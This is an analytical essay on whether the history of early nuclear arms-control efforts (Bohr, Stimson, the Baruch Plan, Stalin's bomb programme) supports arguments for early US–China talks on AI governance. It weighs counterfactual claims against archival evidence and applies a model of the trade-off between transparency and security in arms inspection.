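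The Center for American Progress quotes a commentary in which China's state broadcaster, China Central Television, demanded that the United States first prove that any rules would also bind American companies. This concern resembles Gromyko's.

### What an analogy can do

Hatz's review gives some idea of how scholars use nuclear history more broadly. She searched two academic databases, the preprint server arXiv and the web for English-language work, combining terms such as "arms control" or "nonproliferation" with "artificial intelligence", and then followed up the reference lists. The 43 works she included all draw explicitly on the nuclear domain and are mainly meant to offer insight into AI risks or governance. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations.

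The nuclear comparisons fall into four problem areas: the early development of a powerful technology, which includes Bohr and Baruch; international security and strategy; international institutions and agreements; and domestic safety regulation, where the model is the nuclear power industry. Hatz sees a shift over time from the 1940s towards the IAEA, the nonproliferation treaty and arms control. She suggests that AI may be changing so fast that the most relevant comparison changes before researchers have finished with the last one.

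Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful without a close resemblance, in reply to critics who often object that AI and nuclear weapons are too different to compare usefully. An analogy can supply concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe a new rivalry precisely. It can also show what not to do, and it can make bold proposals thinkable, because serious people once made equally bold ones to presidents and prime ministers.

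This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't cover the early-engagement argument, which makes a causal claim that concepts and imagination can't establish. Even a cautionary tale depends on a correct diagnosis of what went wrong. Hatz's method is also limited here, because she mapped the lessons that scholars drew and didn't set out to test them against the historical record. She summarises Bohr's appeals, the Acheson–Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan as all proposing that nations surrender the technology to an international organisation. Zaidi and Dafoe, whom she cites for this, reasonably treat Bohr's proposals separately, because he had left most of the organisation's details unspecified.

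Other writers draw different lessons from the same events. For *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) read Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb to learn why scientists kept working on something they knew could wipe out humanity, and concluded that people will very probably build superintelligence if it is feasible. *Are you really in a race?* suggests that the scientists who lobbied for an American bomb may have brought it forward by perhaps a decade, which is a reason to check that a race exists before joining it. *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (The National Interest, 2025) argues for investing in talent and steady research funding to win. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies have misdirected AI policy. The precedent can support racing, stopping or talking, so anyone who uses it to argue for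 talks has to show why that lesson is the right one.

### How many of the calls need 1944–45?

Ten of the works discussed here call for US–China talks, a treaty or an international body to govern AI, but none of these proposals depends on what happened in 1944 and 1945.

Only Kissinger and Allison cite one of the early approaches, Stimson's, and their essay would be just as strong without it. ControlAI and Guerreschi draw on the Baruch Plan. It gives Guerreschi a slogan and a model for the treaty, but the fear of superintelligence behind both campaigns doesn't depend on it. Ferguson uses the atomic monopoly to convey how China's position might look from Beijing, but could make the same point with present facts about chips and cyberattacks. The other six base their arguments on later arms control, deterrence, the 2024 statement or the dangers of AI itself.

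The case for talking to China would therefore still hold even if historians proved that Stalin would have refused every offer. Such proof would weaken the specific argument for talking early, because the atomic bomb is its main example. Kissinger and Allison argue for haste because AI is moving fast, and Ferguson because China is currently weak. Neither essay examines whether Moscow would have been more willing to make a deal in 1944 than it was in 1946.

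## What would it take to show that an opportunity was missed?

Some writers say Moscow might have agreed if Washington had asked in time. *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020), an essay on Stimson and Acheson, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union "might well have reached an agreement" to check the spread of nuclear weapons if Truman had followed the two men's approach. This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if the past had gone differently. Because Truman did not follow that approach, later events cannot directly contradict the claim.

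Many historians distrust counterfactuals, and A. J. P. Taylor thought a historian should never speculate about what did not happen. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, replies that ordinary historical writing is full of them. Anyone who says that secrecy caused the arms race is also saying that the race would have been less intense without it. Some counterfactuals rest on much better evidence than others.

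For the political scientist Deborah Welch Larson, an opportunity existed if both sides preferred, or would have preferred, at least one possible agreement to none. In *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* (1997), she argues that governments with compatible aims often fail to agree because each misreads the other's motives and dismisses its cooperative signals. Her definition doesn't require the agreement to last or do any good. Zartman, who studied failed interventions in countries such as Somalia and Lebanon, looks for options that were feasible and would have produced a better outcome.

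In *Anatomy of Mistrust*, Larson argues that American and Soviet goals were often complementary and that both countries missed several chances to control the arms race because they distrusted each other. The earliest of the five possible turning points she examines is the two years after Stalin's death in 1953, so her findings don't automatically apply to 1944 or 1945, when Stalin made the Soviet decisions.

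### Five tests

The best-known standards for counterfactuals come from *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, by the political scientists Tetlock and Belkin (2020; first published in 1996). They ask writers to specify what changes and what follows from it, to alter as few established facts as possible, and to link the change to its result with principles that are consistent, fit known theory and statistics, and have testable consequences. Lebow finds some of this too strict for history, which has few established laws to apply. The parts of this literature that are useful for judging claims about a missed agreement can be summarized as five tests.

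An opportunity was missed only if the leaders of the time could have taken it, given what they knew. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, applies this standard in *Danger and Survival*, his history of nuclear decisions. The New York Review of Books praises him for considering the decisions from the statesmen's point of view and allowing for their limited information. Lebow criticises Niall Ferguson, whose later work on AI uses the atomic monopoly as an analogy, for neglecting this standard in a book on the First World War. Ferguson suggests that the German general Erich Ludendorff could have obtained peace in 1918 by offering to give up Belgium, but as far as Lebow can tell, Ludendorff never considered it. Still, a leader's reluctance alone can't rule an option out, because then no opportunity could ever count as missed.

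The change to the historical record should also be small. Tetlock and Belkin call this the minimal-rewrite rule, and it excludes counterfactuals such as Napoleon having missiles. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, objects that a far-fetched change can still help explain why something happened, but accepts the rule when the question is whether events could easily have gone another way, as it is here. Even small changes have side effects, as Lebow shows with the 1960 presidential election, which Richard Nixon narrowly lost. A President Nixon might well have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. But he might also have sent American troops to support the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, and if they had overthrown Castro, there would have been no Soviet missiles in Cuba the following year.

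The third test is whether the other side's own documents suggest that it would have responded. Without them, people tend to rely on their own theory of the rival. After the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy administration officials maintained that Khrushchev had sent the missiles because he doubted Kennedy's resolve. Lebow writes that they had no evidence for this, and that material from the Gorbachev years suggests instead that Khrushchev sent the missiles secretly because he expected Kennedy to stop them if Kennedy found out. By the time that material appeared, the mistaken version had already influenced American policy in Vietnam. Even after searching the archives of four countries for a book on Cold War crises, Lebow and Janice Gross Stein found no hard evidence of the motives behind some of the main decisions.

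The resulting agreement would have had to last. Ferguson has also suggested that if Britain had stayed out of the war in 1914, even for a few weeks, Europe might have come to resemble today's European Union. Lebow points out that this requires a German victory, a contented Germany, neighbours who accept its dominance, and no further wars. Such chains quickly become improbable. If each step has an even chance, five steps have a combined chance of about 3 per cent, and eight have less than half of one per cent. Events can also return to their earlier course. The historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker think the Spanish Armada could have landed an army in 1588 and conquered England, but that England would soon have thrown off Spanish rule once Philip II's less capable successor took over.

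Finally, the claim must be falsifiable in principle. Tetlock and Belkin worried that every school of thought would invent counterfactuals to suit itself. During the Cold War, scholars who thought the Soviet Union was expansionist and those who thought it was defensive both did something like this, and neither group stated its theory in a way that evidence could refute. The wording of a question can also affect the answer. Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and also when every more violent outcome became impossible. These questions are logically the same, but the experts thought events could have gone differently for longer when they answered the second. Someone looking for the last chance to prevent the arms race may therefore find one too easily.

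### Two cases in which archives changed the debate

On 10 March 1952 the Soviet Union sent the United States, Britain and France a note about Germany, divided since the war. As GHDI's *Soviet Draft of a German Peace Treaty* explains, Stalin proposed that the four powers negotiate a peace treaty with a new all-German government. Germany would be reunited and join the United Nations, and foreign troops would leave, but it would have to stay out of military alliances. West Germany was two months away from signing a treaty that would have bound it to a Western European army. The Western powers refused Stalin's terms, and historians argued for decades about whether they had missed a chance to reunite Germany.

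Peter Ruggenthaler studied the Soviet leadership's files and concluded that the West had not missed an opportunity when it turned down Stalin's 1952 note proposing a neutral, united Germany. Ruggenthaler (2012), in *Neutrality for Germany or Stabilizing the Eastern Bloc?*, traces the idea for the note to East Germany and its leader, Walter Ulbricht. Long before the Western reply arrived, Stalin had decided to build socialism in East Germany and absorb it fully into the Eastern bloc. The note let him do this while blaming the West for Germany's division. Ruggenthaler (2009), in *Wielki blef Stalina* ("Stalin's big bluff"), adds that the Soviet Union was not yet prepared to accept neutrality even for Austria, and declares the dispute settled.

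Most historians now agree that Stalin's offer to reunify Germany was not serious, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *A missed chance for reunification?*, though a handful of academics still speak of a missed opportunity. They can point to Soviet Foreign Ministry papers, which show diplomats revising the proposal over many months as if they meant it, and to Stalin's apparent disappointment at the reply. Both camps accept that he wanted to prevent West German rearmament, but they disagree about whether he would have given up East Germany to do it. The careful drafting doesn't settle that, because a good bluff would have needed it too. Stalin's policy on Austria is more useful evidence, because the German offer would look more sincere if he had also been offering Austria neutrality at the time.

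The second case is from China in 1949. As the Communists were winning the civil war, the American ambassador, John Leighton Stuart, considered going to Beijing to meet their leaders, but he never went. Shaw (2009), in *John Leighton Stuart and U.S.-Chinese Communist Rapprochement in 1949*, notes that no other episode of his ambassadorship has caused so much speculation. Some American scholars saw it as part of a "lost chance" for good relations between Washington and Mao Zedong, who instead allied with Moscow and within a year or so was fighting American troops in Korea.

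*Brushed Past*, a study of American relations with the Chinese Communists during the Second World War, says that material that came out of Russia after the Soviet collapse made claims of a missed opportunity look greatly exaggerated. It credits the historian Chen Jian with refuting the idea that the two sides could still have worked together in 1948 or 1949. Michael Sheng accepts that Mao and Zhou Enlai were flexible towards the United States while they were fighting Japan, but denies that they ever seriously considered friendship after the war. History News Network (2020) says that Washington tried to engage the Communists in 1949–50 and that an understanding proved impossible.

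The political scientist John Garver thinks there were many opportunities and that Mao rejected them for ideological reasons, according to National Review's *Who Lost China?*, which summarises his review of a book by Chen Jian. He says the United States was even willing to abandon Chiang Kai-shek and let the Communists take Taiwan. So Garver and Chen Jian can agree about Mao but disagree about whether to call this a missed opportunity. The documents also contain more evidence about friendship than about lesser arrangements. Mao might have refused friendship but still accepted cool diplomatic relations that made a war less likely.

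In both cases, Western scholars had imagined a more willing rival than most historians later found in the archives. Two cases are too few to generalize from, especially when they are famous because people argued about them, and Larson thinks there were real chances for agreement later in the Cold War. But they are a good reason not to infer what Stalin wanted from what Bohr or Stimson hoped. The atomic case is also harder to settle, because nobody put Bohr's or Stimson's proposal to Moscow, so no Soviet file can contain a considered answer to it. The other two episodes left records of decisions, since Stalin made an offer in 1952 and American diplomats approached the Chinese Communists in 1949.

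### Bohr in 1944 and Stimson in 1945

| Test | Bohr's approach, 1944 | Stimson's approach, 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Open to the leaders of the time | Passed | Passed |
| Needs only a small change | Failed | Passed |
| Soviet documents suggest a response | Undecidable | Failed |
| Agreement would have lasted | Undecidable | Failed |
| Could be shown false | Failed, as usually stated | Passed |

Roosevelt and Churchill had both met Bohr and knew enough to have taken his advice. Bundy mainly blames Roosevelt for the lack of any serious communication with Moscow before Hiroshima, because Roosevelt kept the whole matter to himself and never looked beyond the immediate decision. Bundy ranks Churchill's opposition second. Blaming the two leaders would make little sense if they had had no choice.

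It would have taken a large change for Churchill and Roosevelt to choose differently. Churchill would have had to give up the Anglo-American monopoly he wanted, or Roosevelt would have had to break the Quebec Agreement with his closest ally in the middle of a war. Bohr's supporters can answer that Roosevelt encouraged Bohr only weeks before the Hyde Park meeting. Zaidi and Dafoe think this encouragement meant little, and that Bohr mainly made Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk.

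No one can say how Stalin would have answered a private question in 1944, and the evidence about his later intentions concerns much larger demands. We also can't judge how long an agreement would have lasted, because Bohr had not proposed its terms. The claim fails the last test as long as Bohr's defenders say that the approach itself would have changed Stalin's attitude. They could fix this by naming evidence that would change their minds, such as an order from Stalin before September 1944 to build a bomb whatever his allies offered.

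Stimson's proposal would have required a much smaller change. Bundy describes Truman as a president who chose among the options his advisers gave him and seldom went beyond them. Stimson, his Secretary of War, gave him this option in writing in September 1945, and six people at the Cabinet meeting supported Stimson. Truman could have made the offer while still deciding in his usual way, though he would first have had to notice that it involved more than exchanging science.

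The claim that the offer would have worked is also fairly easy to test, and the evidence so far goes against it. Stimson wanted the Soviet Union to stop work on the bomb along with the United States and Britain, but the historians Zaidi and Dafoe cite think that after August 1945 Stalin was fully committed to having his own. A halt probably would not have lasted either, because Stimson's memorandum did not provide for inspection. The Soviet test of 1949 took the American military by surprise, so Washington might not have noticed a breach until it was too late.

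Bundy points to a different missed opportunity. He knew Stimson well and had helped him write his memoirs, and he faults Truman for evading Stimson's plea and handing the problem to the United Nations. But he also describes a much more modest bargain that the government never seriously considered, in which the Soviet Union could have made bombs and both countries would have accepted limits on how many they built and how they used them.

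This bargain would have asked much less of Stalin, so he would have been more likely to accept it. It also resembles the agreements that governments eventually reached. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, observes that states adopted the nuclear rules they could agree on, not the most foolproof ones. Still, someone would have had to count the bombs, when there were no satellites and Stalin did not want foreign inspectors. It is also less clear that this option was open in 1945, because Truman's advisers were arguing about how to prevent a Soviet bomb, or how long the Soviets would take to build one, and rarely discussed how to live with one.

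### One history, with no repeat

Even a claim that passed all five tests would rest on a single case, because nobody can rerun 1945 with a different president and compare the outcomes. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that one large shock to the decisions of those years could have changed the result, so the failure of international control is weak evidence of how often such efforts fail.

This is compatible with their view that international control had more than enough reasons to fail, because the shocks they consider are large. One is Stalin dying in the autumn of 1945, which one historian thinks might have brought more accommodating successors to power. Others are a Soviet Union content with junior status, equal military strength on both sides, and policymakers far more worried about the distant future. They doubt that clearer and better-informed policymaking would have been enough, which counts against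 the view that the arms race followed from a few misunderstandings in 1944.

Zaidi and Dafoe advise learning from how people behaved during the episode and putting less weight on how it ended. The episode had one outcome but involved dozens of decisions, and some mistakes recurred. Negotiators misread signals. In October 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, sounded so conciliatory on arriving in New York that American officials expected only mild criticism of the Baruch Plan, but he then attacked it fiercely at the United Nations. Negotiators also made it harder for themselves to compromise. Baruch told the American public so often that removing the veto was essential that he could hardly give way on it later. And officials misjudged what would help a rival. Groves supported publication of the Smyth Report, an official account of how the bomb was made, believing it would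 be of little use to the Soviets, but the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

These warnings are useful to anyone preparing talks with China, but they concern how to negotiate, while the early-engagement argument is about when to do it. Zaidi and Dafoe also acknowledge that their evidence is uneven. They describe mostly American mechanisms because historians have written much more about the American side than the Soviet one.

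### Was it worth trying anyway?

A simpler defence of Bohr is that a small chance of avoiding a nuclear arms race may justify an attempt with little downside. In terms of expected value, an attempt is worth making if the probability of success multiplied by the benefit is greater than the downside. Suppose that Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin each had to agree, then find terms, and the terms had to hold. With an even chance at each step, which is generous in Churchill's case, the probability of success is about 3 per cent. The attempt would still have been worthwhile if the benefit of avoiding the arms race was more than about 32 times as large as the downside of trying.

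How much harm talks would have done is disputed. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that even discussing control carried risks for the United States. Talks might have reduced whatever diplomatic leverage the bomb gave, slowed the American programme, or revealed secrets such as how few bombs there were and Washington's effort to corner the world's best uranium. They would also have raised public hopes, which would have hurt the administration if the talks had failed. Allies could take offence, as Britain and France did when Byrnes dealt directly with Moscow in late 1945. The Soviet Union also faced a risk, because an inspector who could find its plants could tell American bombers where they were.

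Most of these drawbacks come with detailed negotiations. Bohr's opening question would have revealed the existence of a project that Stalin already knew about, and Roosevelt could have declined to say more. The main drawback would have been a quarrel with Churchill. Stimson's offer would have been easy to make but could have been very damaging to carry out, because the United States could have lost much of a four-year lead if the Soviets had cheated. The defence therefore works well for Bohr's first step and less well for Stimson's bargain.

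Larson recommends something close to Bohr's approach. Rivals can overcome distrust through a series of small agreements that let each test the other's good faith at limited risk, or through unilateral concessions that form part of a consistent policy. These steps also give leaders some of the information that historians later get from archives. Similarly, even if Stalin was bluffing in his 1952 note, the Western powers might have found out by negotiating.

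Someone who defends Bohr in this way only has to show that Roosevelt turned down a reasonable bet, not that he missed an opportunity. That claim is more modest and better supported, but it still depends on whether Stalin might have cooperated. If there was a one in thirty chance that he would, the attempt was probably worth a quarrel with Churchill. If there was no chance, Roosevelt would have had the quarrel and gained, at most, an earlier warning of the arms race.

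## Would Stalin have accepted limits if he had been approached earlier?

Stalin probably wouldn't have accepted limits that meant giving up a Soviet bomb. The historians who know the Soviet sources best agree that after August 1945 he intended to have one whatever Washington proposed. The evidence is thinner for the period before Hiroshima, when Bohr wanted to approach him.

### From a laboratory to a crash programme

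Soviet physicists took an interest in an atomic bomb early. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material. The German invasion that June stopped almost all the work. David Holloway, a Stanford historian and the author of *Stalin and the Bomb*, describes how slowly it resumed in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). In October 1941 a spy sent Moscow a British report showing that a bomb was feasible, but nobody acted on it. German armies were approaching the city, and Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trick.

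Stalin restarted the research on 28 September 1942. His order, the Soviet State Defense Committee's *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942), told the Academy of Sciences to set up a special laboratory and to report by the following April on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who took charge, doubted that the work could help win the war and had trouble recruiting. The project sped up from the end of 1944, when Beria took it over from Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister. Even so, in May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov requested only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Holloway estimates that the whole project employed about 1,000 people earlier that year, perhaps fewer.

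Historians disagree about how much Hiroshima surprised Stalin. Holloway calls the bombing a shock, while a Wilson Center article on Soviet plans to occupy part of Japan argues that it shocked him less than one would suppose. But the bombing did change Soviet atomic policy. Two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) created a nine-man Special Committee under Beria to supervise all work on atomic energy. Only two of its members were physicists, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitza, who had invited Bohr to the Soviet Union the year before. Kapitza soon withdrew, after complaining to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who could wave the baton but not read the score.

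In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense. Although the war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and wrecked the western part of the country, officials called the bomb "Problem Number One". By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it, about half of them prospecting for uranium or mining it. Zaidi and Dafoe report an estimate that the programme cost more than the American one.

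In August 1945 the Soviet government's main worry was where to get enough uranium, and it didn't find the large deposits it needed until 1946, in the Soviet zone of Germany. Kurchatov had promised a bomb by 1947, but he had to close his first production reactor for a year, and Beria had to ask Stalin for more time. The test came on 29 August 1949, with about the same yield as the Nagasaki bomb, according to the Carnegie Council (2010). Although the Soviets were two years behind their own schedule, Washington thought they had been astonishingly quick.

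### What the historians conclude

The Soviet government kept working on atomic weapons while it negotiated. On 9 April 1946, the *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, Establishing Design Bureau No. 11* (1946) founded the Soviet equivalent of Los Alamos. On 19 June, Gromyko proposed at the United Nations that all countries ban atomic weapons. Two days later, the USSR Council of Ministers' *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946) set out the bureau's work on two types of bomb, one modelled on the American plutonium design and the other on the uranium design used at Hiroshima.

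The Soviets' work on a bomb during the talks does not by itself prove bad faith, because the Americans were building bombs too. Stalin's correspondence is better evidence, though harder to interpret. In November 1946, after American critics had pointed out that the Soviet proposals contained nothing about control, Molotov suggested adding permanent international control with special inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Stalin agreed, commenting only that inspection of atomic energy should be separate from inspection of other arms, since the first would be permanent and the second temporary.

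Holloway doesn't take this as a sign that Stalin was willing to bargain. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, he argues that Stalin and Molotov paid close attention to these talks without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. They wanted to build a bomb as soon as possible and, in the meantime, to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly. A coherent counterproposal served the second purpose. One of their scientific advisers had warned in October that the Soviet position was weak because the delegates appeared to oppose the whole idea of verification.

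Holloway also quotes Gromyko, who said forty years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". This is limited evidence, because it is a recollection, published by Gromyko's son in 2009, and it concerns the negotiations of 1946. Gromyko explained that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. Read narrowly, the remark applies only if the Americans kept their bombs, and leaves open what Stalin would have done if they had credibly offered to give them up.

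Craig and Radchenko are more certain in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*. They think Stalin was sure that the Americans meant to use the bomb against the Soviet Union, and that he would have stopped at nothing to get his own. Reviewing the book in 2009, Times Higher Education remarked that there were "no Henry Stimsons in Moscow". On this account, Stalin would have rejected any scheme that required the Soviet Union to surrender its weapons to an international authority, however Washington presented it.

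Zaidi and Dafoe cite Zubok, along with Holloway and with Craig and Radchenko, for the judgement that Stalin was fully committed after August 1945. But Zubok also thinks that some American decisions, such as Truman's cancellation of wartime lend-lease aid, may have strengthened the Soviet inclination to act alone. If so, American conduct had some influence on Soviet attitudes, though not necessarily on the decision to build a bomb.

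### Why better diplomacy might not have been enough

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of international control overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. One was Stalin's position. He didn't seem to fear the bomb's destructive power or an arms race, expected to catch up or make do with larger conventional forces, and opposed admitting foreign inspectors. He also regarded scientific exchange as a way to extract information. The Cold War International History Project's *CWIHP Bulletin 4* (1994) presents a 1945 report from Beria to Stalin about Soviet intelligence's attempt to use Bohr as a source.

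Support for a deal was also weak in Washington. American troops were going home, and many officials thought they needed the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Groves would give it up only after governments had outlawed war and could enforce the ban, which he didn't expect. Most officials looked no more than about a decade ahead and felt sure of winning any race in that time. A joke in Washington was that the Russians couldn't deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. Some supporters, including Baruch and his team, wanted a deal only if the United States made no real compromises. OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office, reports that American officials never considered concessions on the overall plan.

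The two governments were also quarrelling over Poland, Romania, Germany and later Iran. Each dispute made the other side look less trustworthy and the bomb more useful. Craig and Radchenko argue that once news of Soviet atomic spying broke in early 1946, it would have been political suicide for Truman to back any plan that meant giving up the atomic monopoly and trusting Moscow.

Another problem was that neither country could hand over everything at once, so any plan had to proceed in stages, and every sequence favoured one side. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium resources first, and the United States could then walk away having learned a great deal and given up almost nothing. Henry Wallace complained to Truman in July 1946 that the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and that the plan required them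 to show both immediately. *Pravda* asked why the Americans could go on making bombs for most of the process. Gromyko's sequence favoured the Soviets, since the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before they had any reliable way to check on the Soviets. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, called Gromyko's proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* and said that it obscured the basic issue, inspection.

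### The transparency–security trade-off

Inspection posed a deeper difficulty. Inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may expose the other to attack or spying, a problem now called the transparency–security trade-off. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) analyze it with a model in which one state might arm and another watches it. They start by asking why states so rarely let the other side look wherever it likes, since doing so would remove the fear of cheating, the usual explanation for why states don't agree to limit arms.

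Take the state that might cheat. In each period it can pay a cost, *k*, for a chance, λ, of acquiring the forbidden weapon. Call the gain from succeeding, compared with being caught and punished, *G*. The temptation to cheat is then λ*G* − *k*. Keeping the deal saves both states the expense of an arms race or a war, and the watching state can use this saving, *S*, to reward compliance. The cheat loses the reward if the weapon appears, or if the attempt fails but the other state detects it, which has probability τ. Leaving aside the discount that states apply to future benefits, compliance is worthwhile only if

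[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Suppose the saving is worth 20 units, a successful breach gains 100, and an attempt costs 1 and has a 10 per cent chance of success. The watching state must then have at least a 39 per cent chance of detecting a failed attempt. If the chance of success rises to 20 per cent, the required chance of detection rises to 94 per cent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Spies and satellites are sometimes enough to meet it. When they aren't, the watched state has to let inspectors in.

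Inspectors checking compliance also learn where the factories are, how strong the defences are and what condition the army is in. If this gives the inspecting state a large enough military advantage, it will do better by attacking, or by building up its own forces, than by keeping the deal. The other state foresees this and refuses to open up that far. This upper limit on openness is the security requirement. When it falls below the minimum needed for transparency, no deal can work, even though both states would prefer a deal to an arms race. If inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

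The Soviet Union in 1946 was close to the worst case for inspection. American planners had great difficulty choosing targets for an attack on it because they knew so little about where anything was, and inspectors would have given them that information. The Soviets had reason to fear an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe list generals, including Henry Arnold and Curtis LeMay, who favoured force to keep the Soviets from getting a bomb, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed making Moscow choose between the Baruch Plan and atomic attack. Inspectors would also have found out how short of uranium the Soviets were. A state may oppose inspection to hide weakness as well as weapons. Coe and Vaynman show that the British Admiralty did so in the early 1930s because inspection would have exposed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

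Coe and Vaynman's theory fits other cases. Governments limited battleships between the world wars because spies could see a battleship under construction, but failed to limit air forces because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but limits succeeded in the 1970s, after satellites had improved. Negotiators of the 1987 treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles gave up on inspections anywhere at any time and agreed to more limited ones. The Americans also devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. The evidence on Soviet motives in the 1940s is weaker, because Coe and Vaynman have few internal Soviet documents from the early Cold War and rely partly on public statements, including a 1959 disarmament proposal.

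Craig and Radchenko think that in 1945 neither country could accept even a 1 per cent chance that the other would cheat. In the model, states never need perfect monitoring, but they need something close to it when a breach would be quick and decisive. When only one country had the bomb, and had very few, a handful of hidden weapons could have been decisive. A few hidden missiles mattered much less by 1987, when the Americans signed the INF Treaty knowing that the Soviets could conceal some violations.

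Coe and Vaynman point out that, for the same reason, a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero. This favours the modest bargain Bundy described over Stimson's halt or Baruch's authority, though verifying it would still have required counting the bombs.

### What would have had to be different

Zaidi and Dafoe list large changes that might have led to control, but an earlier approach to Stalin isn't among them. The list includes Stalin's death in 1945, Soviet acceptance of a junior role, equal forces, more far-sighted leaders, fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia, and a successful American effort to halt the Soviet programme by force or coercion, which is the opposite of what Bohr wanted. Stalin's death is the most interesting of these because it wouldn't have required a change in anyone's character or in the balance of power. Zubok thinks it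 might have brought in more accommodating successors. Vaynman argues in a later book that uncertainty caused by a change of leader can make arms control possible, with some governments choosing lightly monitored agreements as a hedge and others taking a calculated risk on intensive verification. There is also a little evidence that a successor in 1945 would have been softer, since Stalin accused Molotov of being too soft on the West. But Molotov and Beria had both run the bomb project, and when Stalin did die, in March 1953, his successors went ahead with a thermonuclear test that August.

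Imagining talks delayed until parity gives less support to the case for early talks. At the end of 1947 the United States had only 13 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none, but the Soviet army was much larger than the American one. It was hard to say how many divisions a bomb was worth. Waiting for equal forces might have made a fair exchange easier to define, but it would have meant waiting for the Soviet bomb that Stimson hoped to prevent.

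### Less suspicion, or a slower race

Most of this evidence concerns Stalin after Hiroshima, but Bohr wanted to approach him before the bombing. When Roosevelt turned Bohr down in September 1944, the Soviet project was a small laboratory effort led by a man who doubted its purpose. According to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, the project became a high-priority industrial effort in the weeks after Hiroshima.

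Bohr did not make talks conditional on Stalin renouncing the bomb. A defender of early talks can argue that Bohr and Stimson would have counted it a success if the Soviets had built their bomb more slowly or with less suspicion of the Americans. This argument fits Bohr's opening step better than Stimson's offer. Stimson said that Soviet attitudes mattered more to him than the date of a Soviet bomb, but he also proposed that the Soviets stop work on the bomb, 22 days after Stalin had given that work top priority.

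There is some evidence that an earlier approach might have made Stalin less suspicious. In American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway says that Stalin and the people around him saw the bombing as directed against the Soviet Union. In three Soviet memoirs, Stalin responds to Truman's hint at Potsdam by saying, more or less, that the Soviets must speed up their own work or the Americans would use the bomb to shape the peace. The two governments then added to the suspicion by hardly talking. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that between Hiroshima and June 1946 they agreed to set up a UN commission but never discussed what the bomb meant for relations between them.

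Holloway thinks that if Truman had told Stalin plainly about the bomb at Potsdam, as the Interim Committee advised, it might have eased some of the bomb's "poisonous legacy." He is much less hopeful about Bohr's larger idea, that both governments would come to see the weapon as a common threat. He says he held something like Bohr's view when he began *Stalin and the Bomb* but no longer did when he finished. He also raises the possibility that Stalin would have taken the news as a threat, since the Americans would have been announcing a weapon he lacked and refusing to explain how it worked, but says he doesn't know.

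Stalin's wider plans also make it less likely that approaching him earlier would have achieved much. He expected rivalry among the capitalist powers to cause another great war in twenty or thirty years, though he didn't expect the United States to attack soon. He invested heavily in rockets, radar and jet engines as well as the bomb. A friendly approach from Roosevelt would not have changed his forecast, which rested on Leninist theory and on what had happened after the First World War.

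The best evidence that the race could have been slower is that Soviet priorities closely followed American achievements. The atomic bomb became urgent after Hiroshima. Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with a hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1949, but Beria did nothing until Truman announced the American programme early in 1950. Within weeks Stalin had signed decrees to build one. The announcement clearly set the timing, although Beria had delayed because he was busy with the first atomic test, not as a policy of restraint.

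This supports Bohr's proposal less than it might seem to, because he hadn't proposed that the United States refrain from using its bomb. If Roosevelt had spoken to Stalin in 1944, Truman could still have bombed Hiroshima, which is what set off the Soviet crash programme. An early official warning might even have started the programme sooner, by confirming reports that Beria had once suspected were disinformation. To slow the Soviets much, the Americans would probably have had to forgo a public demonstration of the bomb's power, but in 1945 they were trying to use it to end the war.

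The record modestly supports the idea that a franker conversation at Potsdam would have reduced suspicion, but there is very little support for the idea that talking alone would have slowed the Soviet programme. A halt to American bomb work might have slowed it, but by the time Stimson proposed one, Stalin had other reasons to continue.

### Dealing with a committed rival

If a rival is committed to getting the technology, the leading country shouldn't make giving it up a condition of talks. The terms most likely to survive are those that let the rival keep the technology, such as limits on numbers, rules for use, and warnings that prevent accidents or panic. These terms also need less inspection, so the rival risks less by accepting them.

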